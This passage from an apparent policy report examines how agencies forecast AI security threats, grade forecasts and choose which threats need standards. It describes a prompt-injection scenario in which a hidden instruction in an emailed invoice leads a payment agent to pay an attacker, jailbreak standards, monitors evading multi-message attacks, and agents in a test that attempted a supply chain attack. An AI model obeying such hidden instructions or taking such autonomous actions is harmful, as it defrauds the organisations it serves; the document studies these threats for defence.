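Mattioli and colleagues recommended collecting evidence all year and reviewing the threats at an annual workshop. But ENISA doesn't appear to have published a new edition since March 2024, and its *Cyber Threats* page still showed the 2024 list in June 2026. Limited resources may be part of the reason. In its work programme for the year, ENISA (2026) mentioned foresight only as an aim that supports its other priorities, and warned that its budgetary needs significantly exceeded its resources.

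ENISA has meanwhile developed a Technology and Innovation Radar and released its methodology in April (ENISA, 2026). According to the summary in Icarus Education's *SPECTRO*, ENISA will collect signals from research, markets and policy, and sort them by strength and maturity. It will then assess how fast each technology is developing, how likely people are to adopt it and how it could affect cybersecurity. Regular reviews should keep the entries from becoming outdated, as the 2030 list did.

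The radar could have detected the spread of AI agents much earlier than a survey repeated every few years. It may be less effective at detecting new attacks, because it follows technologies on their way to market. A new way of hiding instructions in a web page has no market and may need no new technology, so ENISA would still have to find it through research papers, vulnerability reports and tests.

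### What to ask experts, and what not to

Surveys and workshops can cover a wide range of topics, including some that a team testing language models would have little reason to think about, such as satellites, medical implants or a shortage of trained staff. Surveys and workshops also help organisations that don't answer to each other agree on priorities. The experts in ENISA's first exercise came from 19 member states, and ENISA (2025) used the updated list as one of the sources for its first report on the state of cybersecurity in the Union.

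Surveys and workshops are much worse at finding specific attacks. Joinson and colleagues found that people asked to think five to ten years ahead talked mostly about broad effects on society, and that turning the results into concrete research questions took further work. In 2023, ENISA ranked a skills shortage as the second-highest threat, a real problem that no control for AI systems can fix.

These exercises are also unreliable for predicting dates when a field moves quickly. While CRANE's exercise was still running, the AI Security Institute shortened its estimate of how long models' hacking skills take to double. An agency can repeat that kind of measurement for every new model, but it can't reconvene 40 experts each time.

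An agency that wants material for a standard can run the same kind of workshop on a narrower question. It could give the group a diagram of one real system, such as an agent that reads suppliers' emails and pays invoices, along with the latest entries from the agency's log of signals. The group should include people who run such systems and professionals who test their security by attacking them. The organisers would ask how an attacker could get a false invoice paid next month, rather than what might happen over the next decade. On the final form, participants would list implications, existing tools and research gaps, as they did in CRANE, and also record which part of the system failed, which safeguard would have stopped the payment, and how an auditor could check that the safeguard was there.

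## Writing forecasts that can be checked, and checking them

An agency can use a workshop to work out how an attacker might get a false invoice paid, but a standards committee will also want to know how likely that is and how soon it might happen. Agencies answer such questions in threat assessments. The NCSC has published three on AI since January 2024, and enough time has passed to check some of their predictions.

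### Turning mixed evidence into a probability

The NCSC's assessment team combines classified intelligence with academic research, industry knowledge and public sources, and these often point in different directions. Suppose an analyst has to judge whether criminals will steal data from a British company by hijacking its AI agent. Laboratory tests show that hijacking works, and criminals are building tools for it. But few companies have confirmed such a theft, and stolen passwords work so well that many criminals may not bother. A careful analyst could proceed like this:

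1. Fix the question. "Will at least one British company publicly confirm such a theft by 31 December 2027?"
2. Start from similar cases. If six of the last ten attack methods to reach this stage led to a confirmed theft within the same time, the analyst starts at 60%.
3. Adjust for what is different. Ready-made tools raise the estimate. Companies' poor records of what their agents read lower it, because a victim may never learn the cause. The analyst settles on 70%.
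4. Write down the assumptions, for instance that companies will keep giving agents access to email.
5. Ask a colleague to argue the opposite case, and only then choose the wording.

The NCSC publishes its judgements and some of its reasoning, but not its starting estimates or how much weight it gave each piece of evidence. Some of that evidence is probably still secret. When the government released the second of the three assessments in May 2025, Tech Monitor quoted the minister Pat McFadden as saying it was "declassifying an intelligence assessment". Outsiders can't repeat the analysis, so they have to judge it mainly by whether its predictions come true.

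### The probability yardstick

People disagree widely about what "likely" means. British intelligence analysts therefore use a common scale from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for this work across government. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, a paper from 2023, gives these ranges:

| Phrase | Probability |
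|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The gaps separate neighbouring phrases, so an analyst who puts the chance at 78% has to choose between "likely" and "highly likely". "Realistic possibility" is probably the easiest phrase to misread, because it can sound like a small chance when it means nearly even odds. The scale doesn't include "could", "may" or "possible – perhaps likely", which was the NCSC's wording after the Zero Energy test.

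Journalists can also change the meaning of the phrases by paraphrasing them. In November 2026 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reported that the country "will likely face" AI attacks, which on the yardstick lowers the probability from 80–90% to 55–75%. The headline presented the attacks as certain. The NCSC could prevent much of this by printing the percentages next to the phrases.

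### The NCSC's three assessments

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, looked two years ahead and did not cover threats to AI systems. It forecast that AI would help attackers most with deceiving people, for example by removing the spelling mistakes that give away a fraudulent email. Unskilled criminals would gain the most here, from a low base. Even the most capable states would get little help moving through a network after breaking in. The forecast assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" during the period, and the report said that this assumption needed regular review.

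By May 2025, when the NCSC published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, its emphasis had moved from deception to software flaws. It judged that the most significant development would "highly likely" be AI that helps attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities. The time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack had already shrunk to days, and AI would almost certainly shorten it further. The NCSC did cover attacks on AI systems this time, writing that prompt injection and supply chain attacks could already give an intruder a way through an AI system into the systems connected to it. It also warned that "technical surprise is likely", which is a useful admission, though nobody can plan around it.

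The third assessment came out on 3 November 2026 and looks ahead to 2028. *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the NCSC judged it highly likely that Russia, China and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations by then. The NCSC expected attackers mainly to speed up and scale existing techniques, rather than hand whole attacks to autonomous systems. The agency's annual review, published the same day, contained the ransomware forecast. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports the review's more hopeful judgement that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they control the systems under attack.

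All three times, the NCSC expected AI to improve existing methods of attack rather than create new ones. The evidence so far supports this. Constantin (2026), in *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028*, reported that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts. But the NCSC's forecast would be hard to prove wrong. If an AI model found a thousand unknown flaws in a week, the NCSC could still describe that as an old technique used faster.

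The latest assessment, published in November, also became dated quickly. Four weeks later, the NCSC announced "a major step change" in AI's offensive capability. The two statements can both be true, since the assessment is mostly about what attackers will do and the announcement about what models can do. But a company that had based its plans on the assessment already had reason to review them. In June, the Five Eyes agencies had warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026).

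### Did the predictions come true?

Six dated claims from the 2023 paper and the first two NCSC assessments give a mixed picture as of December 2026:

| Prediction | Stated likelihood | Made by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI will fully automate hacking by 2025 | Unlikely | UK government, 2023 | Correct: it did not |
| Open-source models will be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025 | Highly unlikely | UK government, 2023 | Correct: they were not |
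| AI will increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years | Almost certain | NCSC, 2024 | Too vague to judge |
| Training AI on quality data will remain crucial for using it in cyber operations to 2025 | None given | NCSC, 2024 | Failed |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will be developed by 2027 | Unlikely | NCSC, 2025 | Open, and in trouble |
| Attackers will exploit AI systems as a way into other systems by 2027 | Almost certain | NCSC, 2025 | Open, probably correct |

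**Automated hacking by 2025.** The paper gave the deadline as both "by 2025" and "over the next 18 months", which could mean the start of 2025, that spring or the end of the year. The forecast holds on any of these readings. No model finished the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack until 2026. The nearest thing to a counterexample came in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model for 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign, but people still chose the targets and made the key decisions.

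The forecast about **open-source models** is the best written of the six, because anyone can compare open and closed models on the same tests. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that the best open models still trailed the best closed ones by several months in hacking skill.

The NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. But attacks can increase for many reasons. The NCSC's annual count of "nationally significant" incidents rose from 89 in the year to August 2024 to 204 a year later, then fell to 80 in the latest review. By the agency's test, these counts would mean that attackers became effective at using AI in 2025 and lost that ability in 2026, which is unlikely. The surge in AI-assisted phishing by early 2025 shows that criminals were using AI, but not how many attacks they would have made without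 it.

**Quality training data.** In 2024 the NCSC's analysts seem to have pictured attackers training their own models on stolen data and malware. They therefore thought it highly likely that sophisticated uses would remain limited to groups with good data, expertise and money. Instead, attackers used the same general-purpose models as everyone else. The Chinese group did so within the forecast period, and the low-skilled attacker who broke into devices in February 2026 did so just after it ended. By September, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) was reporting a worry almost the opposite of the NCSC's original expectation. The analysts had, however, seen a realistic possibility that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread.

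On fully automated attacks, the NCSC added in 2025 that skilled people would "need to remain in the loop". In a laboratory demonstration, GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy network without help from skilled people. The forecast's wording leaves unclear whether such a demonstration counts as "development". If it does, the forecast has already failed, but if only a real attack on a defended company counts, the forecast may still hold.

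**Attacks through AI systems.** This is the only one of the six forecasts that concerns attacks on AI, so it matters most to people who write AI security standards. Criminals were building tools to target AI agents by 2026, which suggests the NCSC was right, although confirmed victims are harder to find.

These grades involve judgement, and another reader could reasonably change two or three of them, which is as much a problem with the forecasts as with the grading.

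### The Brier score

Saying that a forecast was right or wrong ignores how confident the forecaster was. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score in 1950 that takes this into account. For a single yes-or-no forecast it is:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and squaring the difference penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A forecast of 0.85, the middle of the "highly likely" range, scores (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225 if the event happens and (0.85 − 0)² = 0.7225, about 32 times as much, if it doesn't.

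One score is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, because even a very good forecaster will sometimes give 85% to an event that doesn't happen. The average over many forecasts is more useful. Someone who answers 50% to every question will average 0.25. If the events an agency calls 85% likely happen 85% of the time, its average on them will be about 0.13. If they happen only 60% of the time, the average rises to about 0.30, and the agency would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

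Using the middle of each range, the UK government scores 0.09 for its forecast on automated hacking and 0.0225 for the one on open-source models. The average of 0.056 is good, but two forecasts are far too few to show skill. The clearest failure in the table has no score because the NCSC gave no probability for it, although it states in the same document that it uses the yardstick for every judgement. The forecast on fully automated attacks will score either 0.09 or 0.49, depending on how the grader defines "development".

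An agency can also improve its average score by predicting the obvious. In 2023 the government thought it almost certain that larger and better language models would appear. That forecast earns a nearly perfect score but gave readers no new information. A fair test would compare the agency with other forecasters, or with a simple rule such as "next year will be like this year", on the same questions.

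### Why a forecast needs a date and an observable outcome

The ransomware forecast is one of the NCSC's more specific ones, but it will still be hard to grade because "by 2028" could mean before the year starts, about 14 months after publication, or before it ends, about 26 months after. *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives a deadline between the two.

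"AI-powered malware" is a bigger problem. It might mean malicious software that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help, or software that consults an AI model while it runs and changes its behaviour accordingly. Since programmers of all kinds now use AI, the first meaning could soon cover most new malware and make the forecast almost trivial. The second would be a much bolder prediction. A version that people could check might read:

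> There is an 85% probability that, by 31 December 2028, the NCSC will have confirmed at least one ransomware attack on a British critical infrastructure operator in which the malware used an AI model while running.

A drawback of this wording is that an attack nobody investigates properly won't count. The analysts might also want to lower the probability once they have to commit to the narrower meaning, and it would be useful to know if they did.

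Phrases such as "at scale" also need definitions that can be checked. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reported an NCSC forecast that attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale" across critical infrastructure by 2028. The agency handled 200 incidents affecting that infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026, which gives it a baseline. It could define "at scale" as, for example, 50 AI-enabled attacks of the kind it forecast within any five months.

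Checking a forecast also requires evidence of what happened. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make regulated organisations report significant incidents to the NCSC within 24 hours, according to O'Sullivan. These reports would help with grading forecasts if they recorded whether the attacker used AI or went through an AI system. But the NCSC would then hold most of the evidence about its own forecasts. An outside body with security clearance could grade the forecasts and publish only the scores.

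A forecast can turn out wrong because people acted on it. If operators read the ransomware forecast, replace their old equipment and stop the attack, the NCSC gets a poor Brier score (0.7225) even though its warning worked. Analysts can partly deal with this by making the forecast conditional. The NCSC did so in 2025, when it saw a realistic possibility of critical systems becoming more vulnerable by 2027 "assuming a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations". To grade that forecast, someone would have to measure the mitigations too, for instance by tracking how quickly operators install patches. Forecasting attempted attacks separately from successful ones would also help, because better defences reduce attempts less than they reduce successes.

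### Looking back at horizon scans in other fields

Forecasts can be scored, but most horizon scans list topics without probabilities, and few organisations go back to check what became of them. *Ten Years On* (Sutherland and colleagues, 2019), an exception from conservation science, reviewed 15 topics that a global scan had identified in 2009 as emerging issues for biodiversity. Five had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged.

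The scan got 11 out of 15 issues right if moderate effects count as a hit, and five out of 15 if they don't. Sutherland also led the original scan, so the grading wasn't fully independent. A review that starts from the original list can reveal false alarms, but not the issues the scan missed.

Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, evaluated a British early warning system for new health technologies as if it were a diagnostic test. This method can count both the important developments a scan catches and the false alarms it raises, just as a doctor can count the sick patients a test detects and the healthy ones it wrongly flags.

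Suppose an AI security agency logs 100 signals and flags 20 of them as serious. Three years later, 15 of the 100 have turned into real attacks, including ten that the agency had flagged. It caught two-thirds of the real threats and missed the other five. It also correctly ignored 75 of the 85 signals that came to nothing, but half of its warnings were false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a false alarm does, and an unnecessary standard does much more harm than unnecessary advice.

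These methods should carry over to AI better than the results will. New drugs must pass trials and win approval before many patients receive them, so health scanners can watch a known pipeline and agree on when a technology has arrived. Attackers don't register their methods, and they change them when defenders respond. Conservation scientists could wait ten years to check their list, but an AI security agency that waited that long would be grading forecasts about systems no longer in use. It should probably check every six months.

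Agencies may also underestimate the speed of change, which is behind the best-documented errors in AI security scanning so far. ENISA's experts ranked AI-assisted cyberattacks only 16th out of 21 threats, and CRANE's list put mainstream use of AI agents in the 2030s. Two exercises are thin evidence, and people notice overlooked threats that later become common more than warnings that come to nothing. To find out which mistake it makes more often, an agency would have to record the signals it rejected, with the date and reason, and review them alongside the ones it acted on.

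## Deciding which threats need a standard

An agency that records the signals it rejects also needs consistent reasons for rejecting them. Most threats on its list will never need a standard. Committees can take on only a few subjects at a time, every new requirement costs companies money, and other responses are quicker. The agency can sort most cases by asking four questions about each threat:

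1. Is it real, and will it last?
2. Do existing controls already cover it?
3. Is there a control that works, and can someone check it?
4. Would a standard arrive in time?

### Real and lasting threats

A threat is real if the attack works on systems people use, which a test or a confirmed incident can show. Whether it will last depends mostly on where the weakness lies. The flaw in Amazon's agent tools was real, but an upgrade removed it, so a committee had no reason to write a requirement about it.

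Prompt injection is likely to last much longer. In December 2025 the NCSC warned that many developers were wrongly comparing it to SQL injection, as Mitchell reported in *NCSC warns AI prompt injection could drive huge UK data breaches* (2025). In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and users' input to the database separately. Language models receive both as one stream of text, so the same fix isn't available.

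The NCSC calls language models "inherently confusable" and disputes claims that anyone can stop prompt injection, according to *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches*, a summary by the British industry association ADS. It fears that the resulting breaches could affect people into the next decade. A new kind of model that reliably separated instructions from data would overturn this judgement, so agencies that rely on the judgement should record it as an assumption.

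### Gap analysis

A gap analysis compares the controls that would stop an attack with those that existing standards require. For example, an attacker could email a false invoice containing a hidden instruction to an AI agent that reads suppliers' emails and pays invoices. If the agent follows the instruction, it sends the money to the attacker's account.

The analyst goes through the attack step by step. Ordinary email filters might stop the message, and many security standards already require them. Nothing reliably stops the agent from obeying the instruction. The UK Code limits an agent to the permissions it needs, but this agent needs permission to pay invoices, so the limit doesn't prevent the theft. A standard should therefore fill this specific gap by requiring a person to approve the first payment to any new account.

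In their July 2026 agenda for AI security, Gekker and colleagues propose doing this for whole AI systems. Their matrix would set security objectives, such as isolation, supervision and control of permissions, against components such as hardware, networks, models and data, so that standards writers could see which controls apply to which component. Some cells can reasonably stay empty, since spare hardware, for example, may be impractical for most organisations outside critical infrastructure. The matrix could miss attacks that cross from one component to another, as the false invoice does, and Gekker and colleagues separately ask standards writers to cover those connections.

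Much of the work is determining how far existing principles apply to AI. One session of the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026), a workshop held in the United States in April 2026, looked at how to translate established practices, such as audits and limits on access, to AI systems and where they need adapting.

Some alarming threats expose no gap in existing standards. In November 2026 the NCSC described incidents in which attackers' AI agents probed organisations' internet-facing services in quick succession, taking some offline and breaking into others. In *CTO at NCSC Summary*, the agency's chief technology officer, Whitehouse (2026), quoted its finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agents also used common tools, but the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before. As after the Zero Energy test, committees have reason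 to revisit the deadlines in existing standards, but not to write a new standard for AI.

### Controls that work and that someone can check

A control can be easy to check and still do little. An auditor can confirm that every employee took a course on AI security, but the course won't stop an agent from reading a hidden instruction. An effective control can also be hard to check. If a developer makes its model much harder to hijack, a customer can't confirm this without running tests that adapt to the model.

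Gekker and colleagues want requirements to refer to measurable properties. A standard on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, should name encryption, access controls and network separation, rather than tell companies to protect the weights "adequately". A standard on monitoring should state how quickly a monitor must detect an attack and how many false alarms it may raise.

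The proposal for monitoring conversations shows how much detail a standard needs. An attacker can spread an instruction over several messages, each harmless alone, so a monitor that checks one message at a time will miss it. That monitor would still pass a standard that only required companies to "monitor prompts". The standard would therefore have to cover how testers vary the stretch of conversation a monitor examines, and how much delay is acceptable.

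The control doesn't have to stop every attack. Requiring a person to approve new payees makes hijacking the agent much less profitable, even though the agent is just as easy to hijack.

### Matching the answers to a response

Even a good control may not justify a standard if the threat will be over before the committee finishes. The answers to the four questions point to different responses:

| What the agency finds | Response |
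|---|---|
| The threat is urgent, and measures that defenders already have would help | Urgent advice |
| The threat will last, but no known control works well enough | Research funding |
| A control works, but its details change quickly or the threat may fade within a few years | Guidance |
| The threat will last, existing standards leave a gap, and an auditor can check a control that works | Formal standard |

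An agency can give several of these responses to the same threat. In August 2026 the NCSC issued interim advice on AI agents while it worked with partners on formal guidance, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. The month before, researchers in a government-backed assessment had counted 19 cases across ten test runs in which agents took autonomous actions involving real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent attempted a supply chain attack on an open-source software project, but it failed, and the researchers found no real-world harm. This evidence was enough to support advice on how to constrain agents and shut them down, though too limited for a detailed standard.

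Some threats need none of the four, because the government can fix the problem itself. Two British pilot projects used AI to look for weaknesses in government systems and helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office.

### A worked example

A simple calculation can help rank the remaining threats. The formula, threats and numbers below are invented, and no agency uses this method.

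Value = p × H × e × max(0, (L − D)/L)

Here p is the likelihood that the threat becomes real, and H is the total harm it would then do, spread evenly over its life of L years. The share of that harm that a control would prevent is e, and D is the number of years until organisations adopt the control. The last part of the formula is the fraction of the threat's life that remains at that point, or zero if the threat is already over.

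Threat A is the hijacking of companies' AI agents, which is likely and hard to prevent. Threat B is the poisoning of a public dataset that many developers use, which is less likely but would do more damage. Threat C is a trick that works on one popular AI assistant design, which its makers will replace in two years. A formal standard takes three years (D = 3) and guidance takes one (D = 1).

| Threat | p | H | e | L | Value of a standard | Value of guidance |
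|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 100 | 0.3 | 8 | 15 | 21 |
| B | 0.3 | 300 | 0.5 | 10 | 31.5 | 40.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 80 | 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 21.6 |

For threat A, the expected harm is 0.8 × 100 = 80. The control would prevent 30% of that harm, or 24, if it were in place from the start. A standard would arrive with five of the eight years left, so its value is 24 × 5/8 = 15. Threat C is the most likely of the three, but a standard for it would have no value because it would arrive a year too late.

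Guidance has the higher value for every threat in the table only because the table assumes that it prevents as much harm as a standard. Organisations can ignore guidance more easily. If only half as many follow it, its value falls to 10.5 for A, 20.25 for B and 10.8 for C. A standard is then better for A and B, but guidance is still better for C. The agency could also issue both. For A, guidance in the second and third years would prevent another 3 units of harm, which brings the total to 18.

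The order can depend on a single uncertain number. If B's likelihood is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the value of a standard on it drops to 10.5 and A moves into first place. On the British intelligence yardstick, 0.3 is "unlikely" and 0.1 is "highly unlikely", and few analysts could confidently choose between the two for an attack that has never happened. A longer delay matters less to the order, since B would still be ahead if standards took five years, with A falling to 9 and B to 22.5.

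The formula leaves out the cost of writing and complying with a standard, and the possibility that attackers will adapt to the control. The assumption that harm is spread evenly over time is also doubtful. If most of the damage from A comes in the first three years, a standard is worth much less than 15. The scores are therefore a poor basis for an automatic ranking. They are more useful in an argument, because two officials who disagree about B can use them to find out whether they disagree about its likelihood, its harm or the control.

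### How experts ranked standards

Standards also compete with other work for money and staff. Gekker and colleagues, from the security company Irregular, the research institute RAND and five other organisations, asked experts to rank the options.

The researchers invited 30 people to initial interviews and spoke to five. From these conversations they drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts then attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They proposed more projects and rated each one's importance from 1 to 5. The scores eventually covered 68 projects. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each would take, and two researchers searched public sources for existing work on it. The team then calculated:

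Cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Technical standards rank seventh for cost-effectiveness in the published table. They came eighth by raw score, but the table leaves out a higher-scoring project on assessing and auditing AI companies, which was already on the list of most important priorities. Standards missed the top ten for importance, scoring 32.5 against 35.2 for the project in tenth place. A national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI systems came first.

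The gap between 32.5 and 35.2 is smaller than it looks. Before averaging, the researchers converted the ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. If all 14 participants rated standards, one participant changing a 4 to a 5 would have raised the average by more than six points and put standards in sixth place.

The cost-effectiveness score strongly favours projects that need little effort in areas where little work exists. A shared library of security resources ranked first even though its importance score, 8.75, was the lowest of the 20 projects whose scores appear in the appendix. Dividing each project's importance by its cost-effectiveness gives effort multiplied by existing work, which is about 4 for the library and about 60 for standards.

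Dividing by the number of existing efforts is a sensible way to discourage another general framework for AI security, but it is less suitable for an agency that wants to bring one neglected threat to an existing committee. The experts also rated standards as a single project, so their ranking doesn't show whether prompt injection or data poisoning needs another standard.

Some of the authors could profit from the recommendations. Irregular sells security testing, assessments and audits to AI developers and governments, and according to the paper's disclosure statement, several proposals, including more security standards, could expand its market. Two of the authors co-founded the company and own shares in it, and its staff helped design the study. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a startup that makes tools for monitoring agents.

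RAND had independent reviewers check whether the method favoured these interests. The importance ratings also came from the workshop participants, who didn't rate standards especially highly. Specifications for expert security testing deserve more suspicion. They ranked second in the published cost-effectiveness table and are close to what Irregular sells. The experts also disagreed more about the importance of this project than about any of the other 19 with published scores.

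### The NCSC's research problem book

If no control works well enough, an agency can ask researchers to find one. The NCSC does this partly through its research problem book, a public collection of questions it wants outside help with. It launched the book in August 2023 to cover research needs over the next five to ten years, according to the NCSC's *Annual Review 2023* (2023). In October 2026 the NCSC announced a new chapter on AI, arguing that the latest models were changing what was possible for both attackers and defenders.

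An earlier collection, the NCSC's *The Sociotechnical Security Group Problem Book*, sets out for partners in universities, industry and government what the group needs more research on and why, and invites them to contribute ideas. Its first problem is how to make cybersecurity part of business decisions, which a laboratory test would not have revealed.

Other parts of government use the same method. Britain's Ministry of Defence says in its *Secure by Design problem book* that it lacks the capacity and expertise to investigate all its problems alone, and that outsiders can start work only if they know what the problems are. The problems variously need academic research or new products. The ministry explains why each one matters and divides it into challenges for different kinds of specialist.

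That last step would have improved Ireland's overly broad list of research priorities. A useful entry on hijacked agents would describe the system under attack, what the attacker can change and how well current defences work. It would also state what result would be good enough to put in a standard, such as a filter that still blocks 95% of hidden instructions after a month of attempts to defeat it.

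Publishing a problem costs little, but it doesn't fund the work of solving it. The British government invests in fundamental research on emerging vulnerabilities, according to BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, an interview with an NCSC technical director. Funders could also use the gaps that Lancaster University identified. One is the need for ways to formally verify training data, which is a good candidate for research funding because the problem will last and no committee can yet require a solution.

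Research can take years, and by the time it finishes, nobody may be using the models it studied. An agency can reduce this risk by asking about weaknesses that many designs share. It should also give each problem an owner who reads the results and goes through the four questions again. Otherwise a researcher may solve the problem without any standards committee hearing about it.

### Writing a standard before effective controls exist

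Some threats are too serious to leave until the research is finished, so a committee has to decide whether an incomplete standard is better than none.

One reason to start early is that companies are already using AI. Gekker and colleagues argue for setting standards before AI systems become deeply embedded in critical functions. Without standards, each hospital and bank has to decide for itself what adequate security means. Some will decide badly, and attackers can look for the ones that do.

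Early standards can also set a minimum. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that it is hard to define how much security is enough, but much easier to define what is clearly too little. Its minimal standard concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Under this standard, developers should use defences already common in the industry, and no known or easily discovered version of a set of popular jailbreaks should reliably get a model to help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. A model that fails is definitely behind the state of the art, but one that passes may still be insecure.

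FAR.AI's standard includes methods for combining the listed jailbreaks, so a developer can't pass just by blocking each one separately. This partly addresses the concern about fixed tests raised in the American hijacking study, but a skilled attacker can still invent an attack that isn't on the list.

The case against early standards is that they may give people confidence without reducing harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, argues that a standard has to reduce harm to be credible, and that this is difficult when capabilities shift every few months. It also calls for evidence of compliance strong enough to expose shoddy work and attempts to game the rules. Suppose a committee requires companies to install a filter against prompt injection, and attackers learn to get past it within weeks. Companies will keep paying for the filter because the auditor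 asks for it, and their customers will believe the agents are safe.

Uniformity can also be dangerous. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025) studied the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI applications to outside tools, and found that standardisation had created new routes for attack. A malicious tool that follows the protocol could compromise several parts of a system at once. The paper therefore recommends identifying threats before specifying features. This is only indirect evidence against early security standards, because the protocol is a standard for connecting systems, not for securing them. But a security standard could also create new routes for attack if it led thousands of companies to buy the same filter.

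*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a compromise in which NIST would write voluntary standards for leading AI developers in three phases, with three levels of security matched to increasingly capable attackers. Defences against the two most capable classes of attacker still need research, so developers could start with the protections that already work and meet the harder requirements later. A company could reach the lowest level and advertise itself as secure, so the standard would have to make clear which attackers each level is meant to stop.

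Deciding whether to set a standard is easier for prompt injection than the general debate suggests, because a committee can require companies to limit the damage even though nobody can prevent the attack. ADS reports that the NCSC recommends this approach. For example, a company can already meet the requirement "An agent shall not pay a new account without human approval", and an auditor can test it in an afternoon. "An agent shall detect malicious instructions" isn't ready to be a requirement, because nobody knows how to meet it against an attacker who keeps trying. The committee could recommend detection until researchers develop better methods.

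## Taking a threat into a formal standards body

Once an agency has chosen a threat and a control that an auditor can check, it has to persuade a standards body to adopt them. Britain did this for AI security between 2023 and 2025, and published enough for outsiders to follow how the wording changed. The result is a European Standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025).

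### From guidelines to a draft code

The British work began with the NCSC's 2023 guidelines on secure AI development, which CISA helped to produce and agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The guidelines were only advice and DSIT wanted requirements, so it commissioned four studies to find out what those should cover and whether anyone needed them. DSIT's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* summarises the results, which were ready by the end of February 2024.

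One study surveyed 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it. Of these, 47% had no security practices specific to AI, and another 13% weren't sure. When asked whether they expected AI companies to build particular security features into their products, 39% said no and 33% didn't know. These findings support the case for a baseline, because customers who don't know what to ask for can't put much pressure on suppliers. However, the survey covered only seven sectors, so the figures don't describe British business as a whole.

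Another study, *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* (Garraghan, 2024), collected the advice that governments and industry had already given. It found 45 distinct recommendations in 67 sources, and DSIT used the review to link existing publications to each principle of its draft. Garraghan concluded that the risks strongly justified new recommendations. This is probably right, but Garraghan was also chief executive of Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI. The third study was the Queen's University Belfast review of academic research.

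The fourth, DSIT's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), was a risk assessment by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University. The team reviewed the literature and interviewed two experts and five of Grant Thornton's clients. They then listed vulnerabilities in four phases of an AI system's life (design, development, deployment and maintenance) and separated those specific to AI from ordinary software flaws. They also collected 23 case studies, many of them demonstrations by researchers.

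The researchers chose not to rank the vulnerabilities because they thought any ranking would be subjective. DSIT therefore had a broad list of threats but little guidance on which mattered most. This may be one reason the eventual standard covers so many topics in so little detail.

### What the consultation changed

The draft Code had 12 principles. DSIT extended the consultation on it by a month, to 9 August 2024, and received 123 responses. According to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 80% of those who answered the question supported the plan for a voluntary Code followed by a global standard. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

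These percentages are of responses, so a trade association with hundreds of members counts the same as one consultant. techUK (2024), the British technology industry's association, reported that most members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code, but DSIT went ahead with one.

The comments did change the text, and they made some provisions stricter and others weaker:

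| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Code, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security training material | Organisations shall review it at least every six months | Organisations shall review it regularly |
| Applying controls to known risks | Operators should seek to do so | Operators shall do so |
| Digital fingerprints that show whether a model file has changed | Developers should include them in their documentation | Developers shall release them to others who receive the files |
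| Restoring a system after an attack | Operators shall be able to | Operators should ensure it is possible |
| Red teaming, in which testers play the attacker | Evaluations should include it or something similar | No mention, but operators shall test before deployment and should use independent testers |
| Retiring a model | No principle | New principle 13 on disposal |

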